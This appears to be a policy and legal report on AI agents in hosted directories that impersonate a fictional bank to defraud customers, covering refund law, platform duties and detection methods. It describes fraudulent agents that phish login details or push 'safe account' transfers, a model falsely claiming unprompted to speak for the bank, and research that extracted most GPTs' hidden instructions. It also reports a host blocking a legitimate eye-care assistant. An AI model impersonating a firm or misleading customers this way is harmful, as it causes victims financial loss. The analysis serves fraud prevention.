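The host repays only what the bank pays under Articles 56 and 59, so its liability depends on when the bank owes the customer a refund.

Article 56 normally requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment, meaning one the customer did not approve, by the end of the next business day. The law firm Linklaters, summarising a Parliament press release, writes that a payment counts as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes it. Under Article 60, the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if a thief used her stolen login details. She bears none of it if she could not have detected the theft before the payment, or if the bank failed to require strong customer authentication,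 the two-step check that usually involves a code or a phone. If she was grossly negligent, she bears the whole loss.

Banks often refuse refunds by alleging that the customer was grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes its ruling of 15 October 2026 in such a case, C-70/25. A Polish woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website. She typed in her login details, and the thief transferred about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court held that the bank had to refund her first, and could then try to recover the money from her if it proved gross negligence. A bank may withhold an immediate refund only if it reasonably suspects that the customer herself committed fraud, and it must report that suspicion to the national authority.

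The new Regulation would partly undo this ruling, which interprets the current directive. Under Article 56, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect gross negligence could withhold the refund while it investigates. It would have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. Before deciding, it would have to ask the customer for her account of events, and it could not treat her silence alone as proof. A customer deceived by a fake help desk would therefore probably wait longer for her money under the new rules.

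Article 59 covers payments that a customer approved because someone deceived her. The customer ordinarily bears such losses, but the article makes an exception for consumers manipulated by a third party pretending to be their own bank, if the fraudster used "communication channels attributed to" that bank. The customer must notify the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or justify a refusal on the ground that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

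Parliament's 2024 text would have extended the refund to scams in which the fraudster posed as any other relevant public or private body, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Council did not accept the extension, and the agreed Article 59 protects customers only when the fraudster impersonates their own bank.

### Is a stranger's agent the bank's channel?

Article 59's phrase about channels fits the usual telephone scam. The Portugal Brief explains that it covers calls, texts and emails that display the bank's name as the caller or sender. It less clearly covers an agent on another company's servers, and the articles on refunds do not mention such agents.

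A customer would argue that "attributed to" is broader than "belonging to". A call counts if the display shows the bank's number, even though the bank does not own the fraudster's telephone line. An agent listed in a well-known directory with Larkmoor's name and logo gives her at least as much reason to attribute the conversation to the bank. Article 59 also directs banks to guard against fraudsters who "replicate and misuse" their channels, and a fake help desk replicates a real one.

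Larkmoor would rely on the same sentence, which requires safeguards for the bank's own channels. A bank has no technical means of protecting a directory that somebody else runs. On this reading, Article 59 makes banks pay for weaknesses in the systems they use to reach customers, and if Larkmoor has never offered support through the host, the fraudster had no channel there to copy. The argument would be much weaker if Larkmoor published an official agent in the same directory, because customers would then have good reason to expect it there.

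The outcome may also differ between versions of the agent. "Larkmoor Bank Support" displays the bank's identity before the conversation starts, as a faked caller ID does. The instructed agent has a neutral listing, so it is closer to a caller from an unknown number who says he works for the bank. Article 59 requires both a false claim and a channel attributed to the bank, so the instructed agent probably falls outside it.

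If the agent is not the bank's channel, Larkmoor owes no refund under Article 59, and the host has nothing to reimburse. If the bank refunds the customer out of goodwill, it is unclear whether it can pass the cost on, because Article 78(1a) covers sums paid *under* the two articles. To recover the money, Larkmoor would have to argue that Article 59 obliged it to pay, which it would prefer to deny when a customer asks for a refund.

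### Four ways to lose €4,000

Suppose the Regulation already applies, and a customer of Larkmoor's Irish branch loses €4,000 through a hosted agent. She did not act fraudulently or with gross negligence, and she promptly reported the loss to the bank and the police.

In the first case, an agent called "Larkmoor Bank Support" tells a customer that thieves have access to her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe" one. She approves the transfer. Another customer had reported the agent two weeks earlier with a link and a saved conversation, but the host did nothing. If the agent counts as the bank's channel, Larkmoor refunds her €4,000 and recovers it from the host. If it does not, she bears the loss unless she wins a consumer-law claim against the host.

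The second case is the same, except that nobody has complained and the host knows nothing about the agent. Larkmoor still refunds her, but the host keeps its exemption, so the bank bears the €4,000.

In the third case, the agent poses as a furniture shop and the customer approves a payment for a sofa that does not exist. Article 56 does not help her because she approved the payment, and Article 59 does not help because the agent did not pose as her bank. If the host ignored a notice about the agent, the payment rules still don't help her, but the host loses its exemption from liability and she can sue under the consumer law described above. Article 6(3) may also help her if the host handled the checkout in its own name.

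She may also recover her loss from Larkmoor if the bank breached one of its own duties. Article 65 requires a bank to suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and Article 83 requires it to monitor transactions before executing them. But Article 78(1a) does not list refunds under those articles, so Larkmoor could not use it to recover the money from the host, even if the host had ignored repeated warnings.

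In the fourth case, the agent asks her to type in her login details, and the thief uses them to make the payment. Because the payment is unauthorised, Larkmoor must refund her under Article 56, though it may deduct €50 if she could have detected the theft in time. The host reimburses the remaining €3,950 if it had ignored a notice. The result does not depend on whether the agent was the bank's channel, and would be the same if the agent had posed as a shop or an airline.

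The table shows who ends up with the loss. The first two rows apply if the agent counts as the bank's channel, and the last two apply if the customer bears the €50.

| What happened | Customer | Bank | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Larkmoor, she approves the payment, host ignored a notice | €0 | €0 | €4,000 |
| Fake Larkmoor, she approves the payment, no notice | €0 | €4,000 | €0 |
| Fake shop, she approves the payment | €4,000 | €0 | €0, unless she wins under consumer law |
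| Stolen login, thief pays, host ignored a notice | €50 | €0 | €3,950 |
| Stolen login, thief pays, no notice | €50 | €3,950 | €0 |

Under the rules in force in December 2026, the host would have no payment-law liability in any row. In the first three rows, the customer would generally bear the €4,000 loss because she approved the payment. In the last two, Larkmoor would have to refund her immediately under C-70/25 and could recover from the host only if it found a basis in national law.

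## Which laws make a host act before anyone complains?

Under the Payment Services Regulation, the hosting exemption and most American trademark rulings, a host can wait for a complaint before acting. A few laws require companies to check or prevent something in advance. In the EU these duties have to be indirect, because Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars any general duty to monitor what users store. A platform may have to check its sellers' identities or study how criminals could misuse its service. Most of these laws don't cover a free directory of agents that only talk, though the UK's Online Safety Act is the main exception.

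| Law | Maximum fine | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 30 | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Applies since February 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | Will bind ChatGPT from around the new year |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
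| US INFORM Consumers Act | $53,088 per violation (2025 figure) | Applies since June 2023 |
| UK Online Safety Act, illegal content duties | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Apply since March 2025 |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | More than A$50 million, or more for large firms | Enacted in 2025; not known to bind any agent directory yet |
| Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day, for ignoring an order to adopt safeguards | Applies since February 2024 |

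### Identity checks on sellers

Article 30 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms that let consumers make distance contracts with traders, except those run by small companies. Before a trader may use the platform, the platform must collect the trader's contact details, a copy of an identity document, payment account details, any trade register entry and a promise to offer only lawful products. It must then "make best efforts to assess" whether the information is reliable and complete, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. It can consult free official databases or ask for supporting documents. If a trader doesn't correct wrong information, the platform must suspend them.

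Like Article 6(3), the rule matters only for directories whose agents can sell. On those directories, it would catch the fake furniture shop if the builder counts as a trader. A builder who calls himself a hobbyist may avoid the check.

The check also establishes the trader's identity but not his right to use the name on his listing. Someone with a genuine company called Harbour Digital could pass every test and then publish "Larkmoor Bank Support". Under the recitals, platforms are not expected to do excessive or costly research. Even so, Larkmoor and the police can much more easily find a fraudster who has handed over a passport and bank account details, and many fraudsters will go elsewhere to avoid that. There is no known published figure for how many impostors Article 30 has kept out.

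The American counterpart is the INFORM Consumers Act, which requires online marketplaces to collect and verify the bank, tax and contact details of *high-volume sellers*, meaning those with at least 200 sales of new consumer products and $5,000 in revenue over twelve months. The marketplace has ten days to collect the details and must suspend sellers who do not cooperate. It must also show buyers the identity of sellers with $20,000 or more in annual revenue, and give people a way to report suspicious activity.

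The Act covers only physical goods, so it doesn't apply to an agent that offers banking help or one that steals passwords without selling anything. Even a fraudster who sells physical goods would stay below the sales threshold by opening a new account for each agent. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the Act, and neither Larkmoor nor its customer can sue under it. In September 2025 the shopping site Temu agreed to pay $2 million in the FTC's first case under the Act, over how it disclosed sellers' details and let shoppers report them.

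### Risk assessments for the largest services

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act come closer to requiring a host to look for impostors, but they bind only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, a category that starts at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Character.AI had about 20 million users worldwide in 2025, so it would not reach that threshold.

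The company behind a designated service must assess it for *systemic risks*, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Article 34, reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), covers risks from the service's design, "its related systems" and the way people use it. The company must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires it to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures", quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

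For a directory of agents, such measures might include screening new listings for banks' names or requiring proof of domain ownership before an agent can be described as official. The Act lets the company choose. OpenAI reported that in 2024 it ran specialised classifiers to detect GPT Store entries that might be impersonating known brands, so it already had a measure it could show an auditor.

These duties concern the system as a whole, so a host does not breach them merely by missing one fake help desk. It could also argue that impostors are too rare to amount to a systemic risk. A regulator's better reply is that the share of listings that are fake is a poor measure of harm, since one convincing fake bank can empty many accounts.

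The Commission's preliminary findings against Temu in July 2025 give some idea of what an inadequate assessment looks like. The Commission criticised the company for relying on general industry information instead of evidence about its own marketplace, and cited a test-buying exercise that found unlawful products. A regulator could test an agent directory the same way, by searching it for agents posing as banks. According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission designated Temu in May 2024 but did not fine it until May 2026, when it imposed a €200 million penalty. The Commission also fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failures in its advertising archive, and AliExpress €550 million in July 2026.

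There is little official guidance on what counts as enough. National regulators and the Commission have published a first joint report on systemic risks, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* lists generative AI and intellectual property problems on marketplaces among the report's subjects. But *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critical study of the report, objects that it expressly takes no position on whether platforms comply and fails to identify good practices, although the Act requires it to. OpenAI therefore has no official benchmark for its checks on impostors.

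Outsiders will be able to do some of the checking. Article 40 gives researchers access to publicly available data on a designated service and lets vetted researchers request internal data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain. With public data, a team could scan a public directory for banks' names but would not see the builders' instructions. Internal data may be harder to obtain. By the end of 2025, Germany's regulator had received eight applications under Article 40, and the applicants had withdrawn six, PPC Land reports.

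A fine would not compensate Larkmoor or its customer. Article 54 lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act, but the customer would have to prove that a proper assessment would have kept this particular agent out, which will be very hard.

### Does ChatGPT's designation cover agents?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine because it had an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, so the deadline falls around the turn of the year. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a higher count of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, which includes only people who used ChatGPT's search feature.

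The European Commission's wording suggests that its designation covers all of ChatGPT. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* names ChatGPT, not ChatGPT search, and adds that the Commission may now investigate the functions behind the designated services and "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine also think the decision does not separate ChatGPT's functions. However, in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University considers it an open question whether the Commission will apply the Act to the search features alone.

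Earlier designations suggest that the Commission can designate part of an app. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that it designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. According to PPC Land, it designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because one feature, Channels, had 51.7 million users. By that method, a directory of agents would need 45 million EU users of its own to become a very large platform.

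The directory can be a platform of ordinary size. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that custom GPTs meet the Act's definition because builders ask OpenAI to store them and any registered user can find the public ones. They add that nobody outside the company knows how many people use them, and that it is unclear how much someone must use them to count as a user. OpenAI seems to accept part of this analysis, since its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the catalogue of GPTs as a service separate from ChatGPT Search.

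The Commission has therefore probably not designated the directory itself, but OpenAI probably still has to consider it when assessing the search engine's risks. An agent that runs in the same chat window, on the same model and with the same web search is hard to describe as anything but a related system. Article 34 also covers how people use the service, which includes building an agent that poses as a bank. On this reading, OpenAI has to consider impersonation, but a regulator would find it harder to demand specific measures for the directory than if the Commission had designated it as a platform. No court is known to have considered the point.

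The question will barely arise for custom GPTs, because OpenAI is retiring them about three weeks before the duties begin. It will then apply mainly to plugins. If the plugin directory became popular enough, the Commission could designate it separately, as it did with the gaming service Roblox. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that Roblox counts as a platform because users publish games for other users to play.

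### Paid promotion and AI labels

The EU's Payment Services Regulation will add a check before publication. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, anyone who advertises financial services on a very large platform or search engine must show that they may legally offer those services in the country concerned, are officially exempt, or are advertising for someone who qualifies. A fraudster promoting "Larkmoor Bank Support" would have to prove a connection with Larkmoor or an authorisation of his own, which Article 30 does not require.

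ChatGPT's designation brings it within this rule, and Olaizola Rosenblat reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in 31 European markets on 24 August 2026. But the check would not cover a free listing, because the Digital Services Act treats information as an advertisement only if somebody pays the platform to promote it. Nor would it cover a paid promotion for a fake shop or airline, unless the promotion offered financial services. Parliament has yet to hold its final vote, and the rule cannot apply before autumn 2028. Parliament's announcement gives no figure for fines.

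Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies more widely but affects impostors much less. A company that supplies an AI system meant to talk to people must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, did not change that date, but it gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a related duty to mark generated content so that software can recognise it.

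Like California's bot law, Article 50(1) does not require disclosing who runs the agent, so an impostor that calls itself Larkmoor's AI assistant complies. Banks use such assistants, so the label may even make the impersonation more believable. There is no known measurement of the label's effect on fraud.

Article 50 also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes, such as a cloned voice of a real bank employee, to disclose that they are artificial. That duty falls on the builder, and a builder who intends to steal will ignore it.

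### The UK's duty to prevent fraud

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users can encounter each other's content to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds, which involve "priority offences". These offences include fraud by false representation and falsely claiming to be an authorised financial firm. The Act covers any such service with a significant number of UK users, wherever its owner is based.

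Ofcom, the regulator, said in an open letter of November 2024 that a site is a user-to-user service if it lets users create chatbots and make them available to other users, and that what those chatbots produce counts as user-generated content. Ofcom specifically mentioned chatbots that mimic real people and are available to others in a library. A directory containing "Larkmoor Bank Support" fits that description almost exactly.

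The letter also settles whose words the replies are, at least for the instructed version. The host has to treat the request for a card number like a message that a user typed, even if the model composed it. The Act does not cover most intellectual property offences, so the misuse of Larkmoor's name matters under the Act only because it serves a fraud.

Fraud requires dishonesty, and when a general money helper wrongly says, unprompted, that it belongs to Larkmoor, there may be no dishonest person behind the claim. The host would then probably have no priority illegal content to prevent. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the illegal content duties. That would cover bots that nobody shares, but it would not by itself turn an honest builder's malfunctioning agent into a fraud.

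In practice, a host's duties depend on Ofcom's codes, since a company that follows them is treated as complying. Under the first codes, from December 2024, large services with a real risk of fraud should open a special reporting channel for bodies such as the police and the financial regulator. Services that give accounts verified badges should have a clear policy for doing so. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that larger or riskier services also find out whether accurate automated tools for detecting fraud exist and, if so, use them. That would be much closer to a duty to search than anything in EU law. Ofcom planned to decide in 2026, and the measure is not known to be in force.

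Ofcom is not known to have fined anyone over fraud. Its early fines were for other failings, such as missing age checks on pornography sites and unanswered requests for information. It is also not known to have published figures on how much fraud the duties have prevented. Separate duties on fraudulent advertising, which cover only the largest services, are not known to have taken effect.

### Orders and sector rules in Australia and Singapore

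Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, enacted in February 2025, requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, and to respond to victims. A business that has good reason to suspect a scam must act even if no victim has complained. If it blocks something in good faith while it investigates, it gets legal protection for up to 28 days. This helps a host that fears a lawsuit from the honest volunteer. Victims can claim compensation from a business that breaks the rules.

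The framework applies only to sectors that the government designates. The first candidates it named were banks, telephone companies and three kinds of digital service: social media, direct messaging and paid search advertising. A stand-alone directory of agents is none of these, but Meta's user-built characters on Instagram and WhatsApp might count as social media or direct messaging. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, to A$2.03 billion, but that was before the framework existed.

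Singapore relies on orders to individual companies under its Online Criminal Harms Act. The police can direct a service to block an account or page if they suspect someone is using it for a scam, and the threshold for suspicion is lower for scams than for other crimes. The government can also order a designated service to adopt particular safeguards.

It first used that second power in September 2025, against Meta. Cases of scammers posing as government officials had nearly tripled to 1,762 in the first half of the year, though not all involved Facebook. The police gave Meta until the end of September to act against Facebook advertisements, accounts and pages that impersonated senior office holders, including by improving facial recognition and reviewing reports from Singapore faster. No known published figure isolates the effect of the order.

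Two months later the police gave Apple and Google an order that would suit an agent directory better. It required their messaging services to stop accounts from displaying names that imitated "gov.sg", the label on official government texts, or to filter out the messages. A company can follow that order by checking names alone, without waiting for a victim. But hardly anyone outside the government has an honest reason to use "gov.sg" as a sender name, while other people could honestly use "Larkmoor" in an agent's name.

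## How well can a host find impersonating agents?

Honest agents can also use the name "Larkmoor", so a host has to look beyond names to find impostors. The host can see far more than the bank because it stores whatever the builder supplied and runs every conversation. Crude impostors are easy to find, but it is much harder to find them without accusing thousands of honest builders.

### What the host can inspect

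A host has five main kinds of evidence about an agent:

- the listing;
- the builder's instructions;
- the uploaded files, which can contain further instructions;
- web addresses, meaning the servers that the agent's actions contact and any links it gives out;
- conversations with customers, within the limits of privacy law and the host's own promises.

Outside researchers see much less than a host does. For *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024), Hou, Zhao and Wang collected 786,036 apps from six stores but obtained the instructions of only 57,317. Published studies therefore probably understate what a host could find. Larkmoor's investigators may still be able to get a suspicious agent to reveal its instructions. In early 2024, Su, Zhao and colleagues got 920 of 1,000 selected GPTs to do so (*GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, 2024).

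The web addresses an agent links to or sends data to are worth checking early. OpenAI tells users that builders cannot see their chats, so a thief who wants card numbers usually needs a link or an action, which connects the agent to an outside server, to receive them. *GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar, 2024) found actions in only 3% of 334,348 GPTs. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) presents a tool that extracts these connections automatically, and a host can read them from the agent's settings. An agent that names Larkmoor and sends data to a server the bank doesn't own is a strong suspect. But this check will miss an agent that persuades a customer to transfer her savings to a "safe" account, because that requires neither an action nor a link.

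A host that finds one impersonating agent can also check the other agents from the same account, although a careful fraudster will use a new account each time. Some builders publish many agents. Of the 6,233 medical GPTs in *Do No Harm?* (2026), one builder had published 690, and the top 20 builders had published 26%.

### Matching names and logos

To match names, a program first removes differences in capitals, punctuation and look-alike characters. It then compares the name with a list of protected names, allowing for misspellings and added words, and checks whether the builder's account belongs to the trademark's owner. To match logos, it reduces each image to a numerical fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or recolours the image, then looks for close matches. No accuracy figure is known for logo matching in an agent directory.

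*LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) tested name matching on language model apps. A tool designed for phone apps generated 625 variants of ten popular names and found 28 real apps using them. The paper's own tool applied 14 rules, including adding words and emojis, generated 14,520 variants and found 206 apps. The most productive rule added a word, as when "Larkmoor" becomes "Larkmoor Support".

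A wider search also finds more coincidences. For the 1,000 most popular apps, the tool found 5,834 apps with similar names, but only 2,871 remained after the researchers excluded popular apps with very common names. The researchers then inspected 347 similarly named apps from six stores by hand. Nearly 19% broke store policies, mostly by encouraging sexual, violent or illegal content, but only 0.3%, about one app, linked to an unknown website, which suggested phishing. These apps resembled other apps, not registered trademarks, so a match with a bank's name is probably more suspicious. Trademark registers also contain ordinary words such as "Chase" and "Target", so matches with them can be coincidences too.

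Names can also be confused because they sound alike. In *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018) found that Amazon's voice assistant consistently misheard certain words in the same way. An attacker could give a skill, an app that people open by voice, the misheard name and receive customers who had asked for a different skill. A host whose agents respond to speech therefore has to compare how names sound as well as how they are spelled.

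An agent can also have more than one name. ChatGPT's first plugins, which OpenAI has since replaced, had one name for users and another for the model. Ren (2024), in *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system*, examined 373 of them and found that the two names were inconsistent in 34. A host that checks only the public name would miss a plugin that used Larkmoor's name only for the model.

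### Checking the builder's web domain

A host can ask a builder who uses Larkmoor's name to prove control of the bank's website. The host generates a random code, the builder publishes it in the domain's public settings, and the host looks it up. Only someone who controls the domain can put the code there.

The host also has to know which domain belongs to the bank. A fraudster who registers larkmoor-support.com can pass the test for that domain, so the host must check the domain against a reliable source, such as a financial regulator's register. An honest contractor will need the bank's help to pass the test.

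Amazon's voice store shows what can happen without such a check. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) examined about 90,000 skills and found that a developer could publish one under any company's name. Developers could also change the code on their own servers after Amazon had approved the skill. Plugins that rely on an outside server carry the same risk, because proof of a domain doesn't guarantee what its server will send later.

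Requiring a web domain from every builder would exclude many honest people. In an outside directory that Zhao and colleagues studied, only 439 of 1,863 authors identified themselves by a domain. It makes more sense to require proof only when an agent claims to represent a firm.

### Reading the instructions

The instructed version of the Larkmoor agent has a harmless listing, so the host has to search its instructions. A text search for "Larkmoor" finds the agent if the builder wrote the name in full, but it also finds the volunteer's guide, which isn't a problem because it only talks about the bank. A language model can judge whether the instructions tell the agent to pose as the bank, as the fake help desk's do, or only to talk about it.

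Antebi and colleagues gave ChatGPT the instructions, files and actions of the malicious GPTs they had built, and it identified the attack in every case. When they gave it conversation transcripts instead, it missed the agents that stole information. A polite request for personal details probably looks like ordinary customer service in a transcript, while the settings show where the details go. The researchers tested both methods only on their own attacks, not on honest agents, so they couldn't measure a false alarm rate.

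A host could also compare an agent's listing with its instructions, since the instructed agent calls itself "Banking Helper" and then poses as Larkmoor. Hou and colleagues had a model score this consistency from 0 to 1 for 42,892 apps, and 35% scored below 0.6. Many of the mismatches were missing information or conflicting details, and a host that investigated every one would have to check about a third of its directory.

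Xie and colleagues' method for finding copied apps is suited to catching fraudsters who republish a deleted agent. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another and divides by the length of the longer text. With their threshold of 95% similarity, a copy of a 500-character set of instructions counts as a match if the builder has changed fewer than 25 characters. A second program compares meaning, so rewording is less likely to hide a copy. Neither program helps find the first impostor, and both will also match agents from honest builders who started from the same public template.

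### Holding test conversations

A host can also talk to an agent as a customer would. A program asks the agent who it is, says "I can't get into my Larkmoor account", and records the replies. A second model then judges whether the agent claimed to be the bank.

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, automated this process for romantic companionship, academic cheating, and breaches of privacy or security. They searched the store for GPTs using words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking". A model wrote five direct requests for each GPT, and another instance of the model judged the replies against a detailed version of OpenAI's rules. Of 782 GPTs, 58.7% broke a rule at least once. The rate was 98% for romantic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. Testing each GPT cost about $0.0125, compared with about $1.25 for five minutes of a human reviewer's time.

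These percentages don't show how many agents are impostors. The researchers chose agents likely to break the rules and asked them to do so, whereas a fake help desk deceives customers who haven't asked it to break any rules. The same testing method would work with different questions, but a builder can prepare for them. If the instructions tell the agent to claim to be Larkmoor only after a customer mentions a locked account, a tester who only asks "Who are you?" won't discover the impersonation.

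Of these methods, only test conversations can catch unprompted impersonation, because the builder supplied nothing incriminating. The host would have little hope of finding it by chance among a million agents, but it can test the underlying model. When Rodriguez and colleagues put 688 of their sets of requests to ordinary GPT-4, the verdict matched the custom GPT's in 93% of cases. If false claims to be a bank follow that pattern, a few thousand conversations with the underlying model would reveal most of the problem. The host could then forbid the model to speak for any company unless the builder has proved a connection. It could also scan customers' real conversations for phrases such as "we at Larkmoor", but that means processing private messages about money.

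| Method | Listing version | Instructed version | Unprompted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching names and logos | Usually catches it | Misses it, unless the program also searches the instructions | Misses it |
| Domain check | Stops it, if the name triggers the check | Stops it only if the host has read the instructions | Misses it |
| Classifying instructions | Catches it if the instructions also claim to be the bank | Usually catches it | Misses it |
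| Test conversations | Usually catch it | Catch it if the questions set off the impersonation | Sometimes catch it, best by testing the model itself |

### What hosts' rules say

Hosts' published rules on impersonation are stricter than their promises to check for it. Hou and colleagues report that in 2024 all six stores had terms of service, but two, Coze and Cici, had no guidelines for builders. Meta already banned "direct impersonation" when the Taylor Swift chatbots appeared.

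OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require builders to keep what they publish about a GPT accurate and not misleading, and make them solely responsible for its content and for output based on that content. OpenAI may test any GPT and remove it at any time without notice, so its contract permits the methods above. But it accepts no obligation to review connected apps and describes third-party apps as not "verified by OpenAI". It also advises people to use only agents they "know and trust", though a customer who opens "Larkmoor Bank Support" believes she is following that advice.

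The terms also let businesses claim their listings in ChatGPT and configure their own "Business Agents". If Larkmoor has claimed its listing, the host can compare other agents with the official one and more easily spot an unconnected "Larkmoor Bank Support". That depends on OpenAI checking claims properly, since a fraudster could otherwise claim the listing first.

OpenAI has related rules against other ways of misusing a name. An October 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* bars attempts to infringe others' intellectual property. Its *ChatGPT Sites Terms*, which govern websites users publish on OpenAI's servers, ban "domain squatting", which usually means taking a web address to exploit someone else's name.

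Enforcement has been uneven. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI evidence of the violations they had found, and five days later it directed them to a public form for reporting each GPT separately. Two weeks after that exchange, seven of the reported GPTs were gone. In the forum thread *GPT rejected for public sharing*, a builder complained that OpenAI had blocked an assistant that helps eye doctors interpret injury scores because it might give tailored medical advice, even though he had already removed the mode for patients.

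### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a directory contains 1,000,000 agents, of which 1,000 are impostors. A test catches 95% of the impostors and wrongly flags 1% of the honest agents. It therefore flags 950 impostors and 9,990 honest agents, so only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are correct. A human reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 900 hours to check them all.

In general, if *p* is the share of agents that are impostors, *c* the share of impostors that the test catches and *f* the share of honest agents that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are right is

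*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching every impostor would barely raise the share of flags that are right, which would still be about 9%. The false alarm rate matters far more. For half the flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 1,050 honest agents.

The assumption that impostors are rare is realistic. GPTracker found 2,051 misused agents, 0.27% of its sample, and at most some of them were impostors. Su and colleagues tested 1,000 GPTs and found eight services that broke OpenAI's policies and none that redirected users to malicious sites.

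No known study has measured *f* for impersonation. Rodriguez and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 40 exchanges, and it was right on 39. Forty exchanges are far too few to reveal errors that occur once in 1,000 cases. A host would have to test about 3,000 honest agents without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. Asking each agent more questions raises that rate if one bad reply is enough to flag an agent. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies and its errors are independent, it will flag almost 5% of honest agents after five questions.

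A host can do better by testing fewer agents. Suppose that 20,000 of the million name a well-known firm in their listing or instructions, and that these include all 1,000 impostors. Of the 19,000 honest ones, suppose 9,000 belong to the firms themselves or their contractors, who can prove control of the right domain. That leaves 11,000 unverified agents. The figures are invented, but they show what each step contributes:

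| What the host does | Impostors flagged | Honest agents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests all 1,000,000 agents | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Tests the 20,000 that name a firm | 950 | 190 | 83% |
| Tests only the 11,000 unverified ones | 950 | 100 | 90% |
| Does the same, but the test wrongly flags 10% | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |
| Blocks all 11,000 without testing them | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |

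Searching for firms' names helps most, and verification helps further by clearing official agents. The fourth row is probably more realistic than the third, because an honest guide to Larkmoor's accounts looks much more like an impostor than a recipe helper does. Without verification, the less accurate test in the fourth row would be right only 33% of the time.

The last row shows the risk of relying on verification alone. Proof of the domain is good evidence that an agent is official, but its absence is weak evidence of fraud, because the card-reader shop, the volunteer and the parodist have no Larkmoor domain either. A host that blocks every unverified agent naming a firm wrongly blocks about ten agents for each impostor it stops.

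Identity checks can also discourage fraudsters from publishing agents. If they drove away 900 of the 1,000 impostors, the original test on the whole directory would flag 95 impostors and still flag 9,990 honest agents, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. The reviewers' work would look even less useful than before, although far fewer customers would be dealing with a fake bank.

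## Do the rules make it worth the host's while to look?

A host that tests only the agents that name a well-known firm can find most crude impostors without accusing many honest builders. It will pay for those tests if they save it more than they cost. The tests can spare the host compensation payments, fines and the loss of customers who no longer trust its service.

Let *L* be the loss that impostors would cause if nobody looked for them, *s* the share of that loss that looking prevents, and *q* the share of the prevented loss that the host would otherwise have had to pay. Let *F* be the fines the host expects to avoid, *R* the profit it expects to keep because customers stay, and *C* the cost of looking, including any business it loses by removing honest agents. The host gains from looking if

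*qsL* + *F* + *R* > *C*.

Looking is worthwhile for the public as a whole if *sL* exceeds *C* plus the harm that mistaken removals do to honest builders and their users. The host's calculation differs mainly because of *q*, which is small when few victims make claims, when the law excuses the host, or when courts award less than the victims lost.

### One directory under four rules

Suppose, using invented figures, that a directory contains 1,000 impostors and each will cheat one customer out of $5,000, so *L* is $5 million. Detection costs $1 million and prevents 95% of the loss, or $4.75 million. Ignoring mistaken removals, detection leaves the public $3.75 million better off. Suppose also that one victim in ten claims compensation and, for now, that the host loses no business because of the fraud.

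If the host is liable only after it receives a notice, it can wait for complaints and delete each agent when someone reports it. It then avoids liability whether or not it looks for impersonators itself.

If the host is liable where it had reason to know, its liability depends on what it already had in its files. Suppose 200 of the impostors came from builders whose payment cards matched accounts the host had closed for fraud. If one victim in ten claims, those agents would cost the host $100,000, and a search would reduce that to $5,000. A stricter court might hold that any reasonable host would have searched. The host would then owe compensation for all the harm a search would have prevented, which is $475,000 at the same claim rate.

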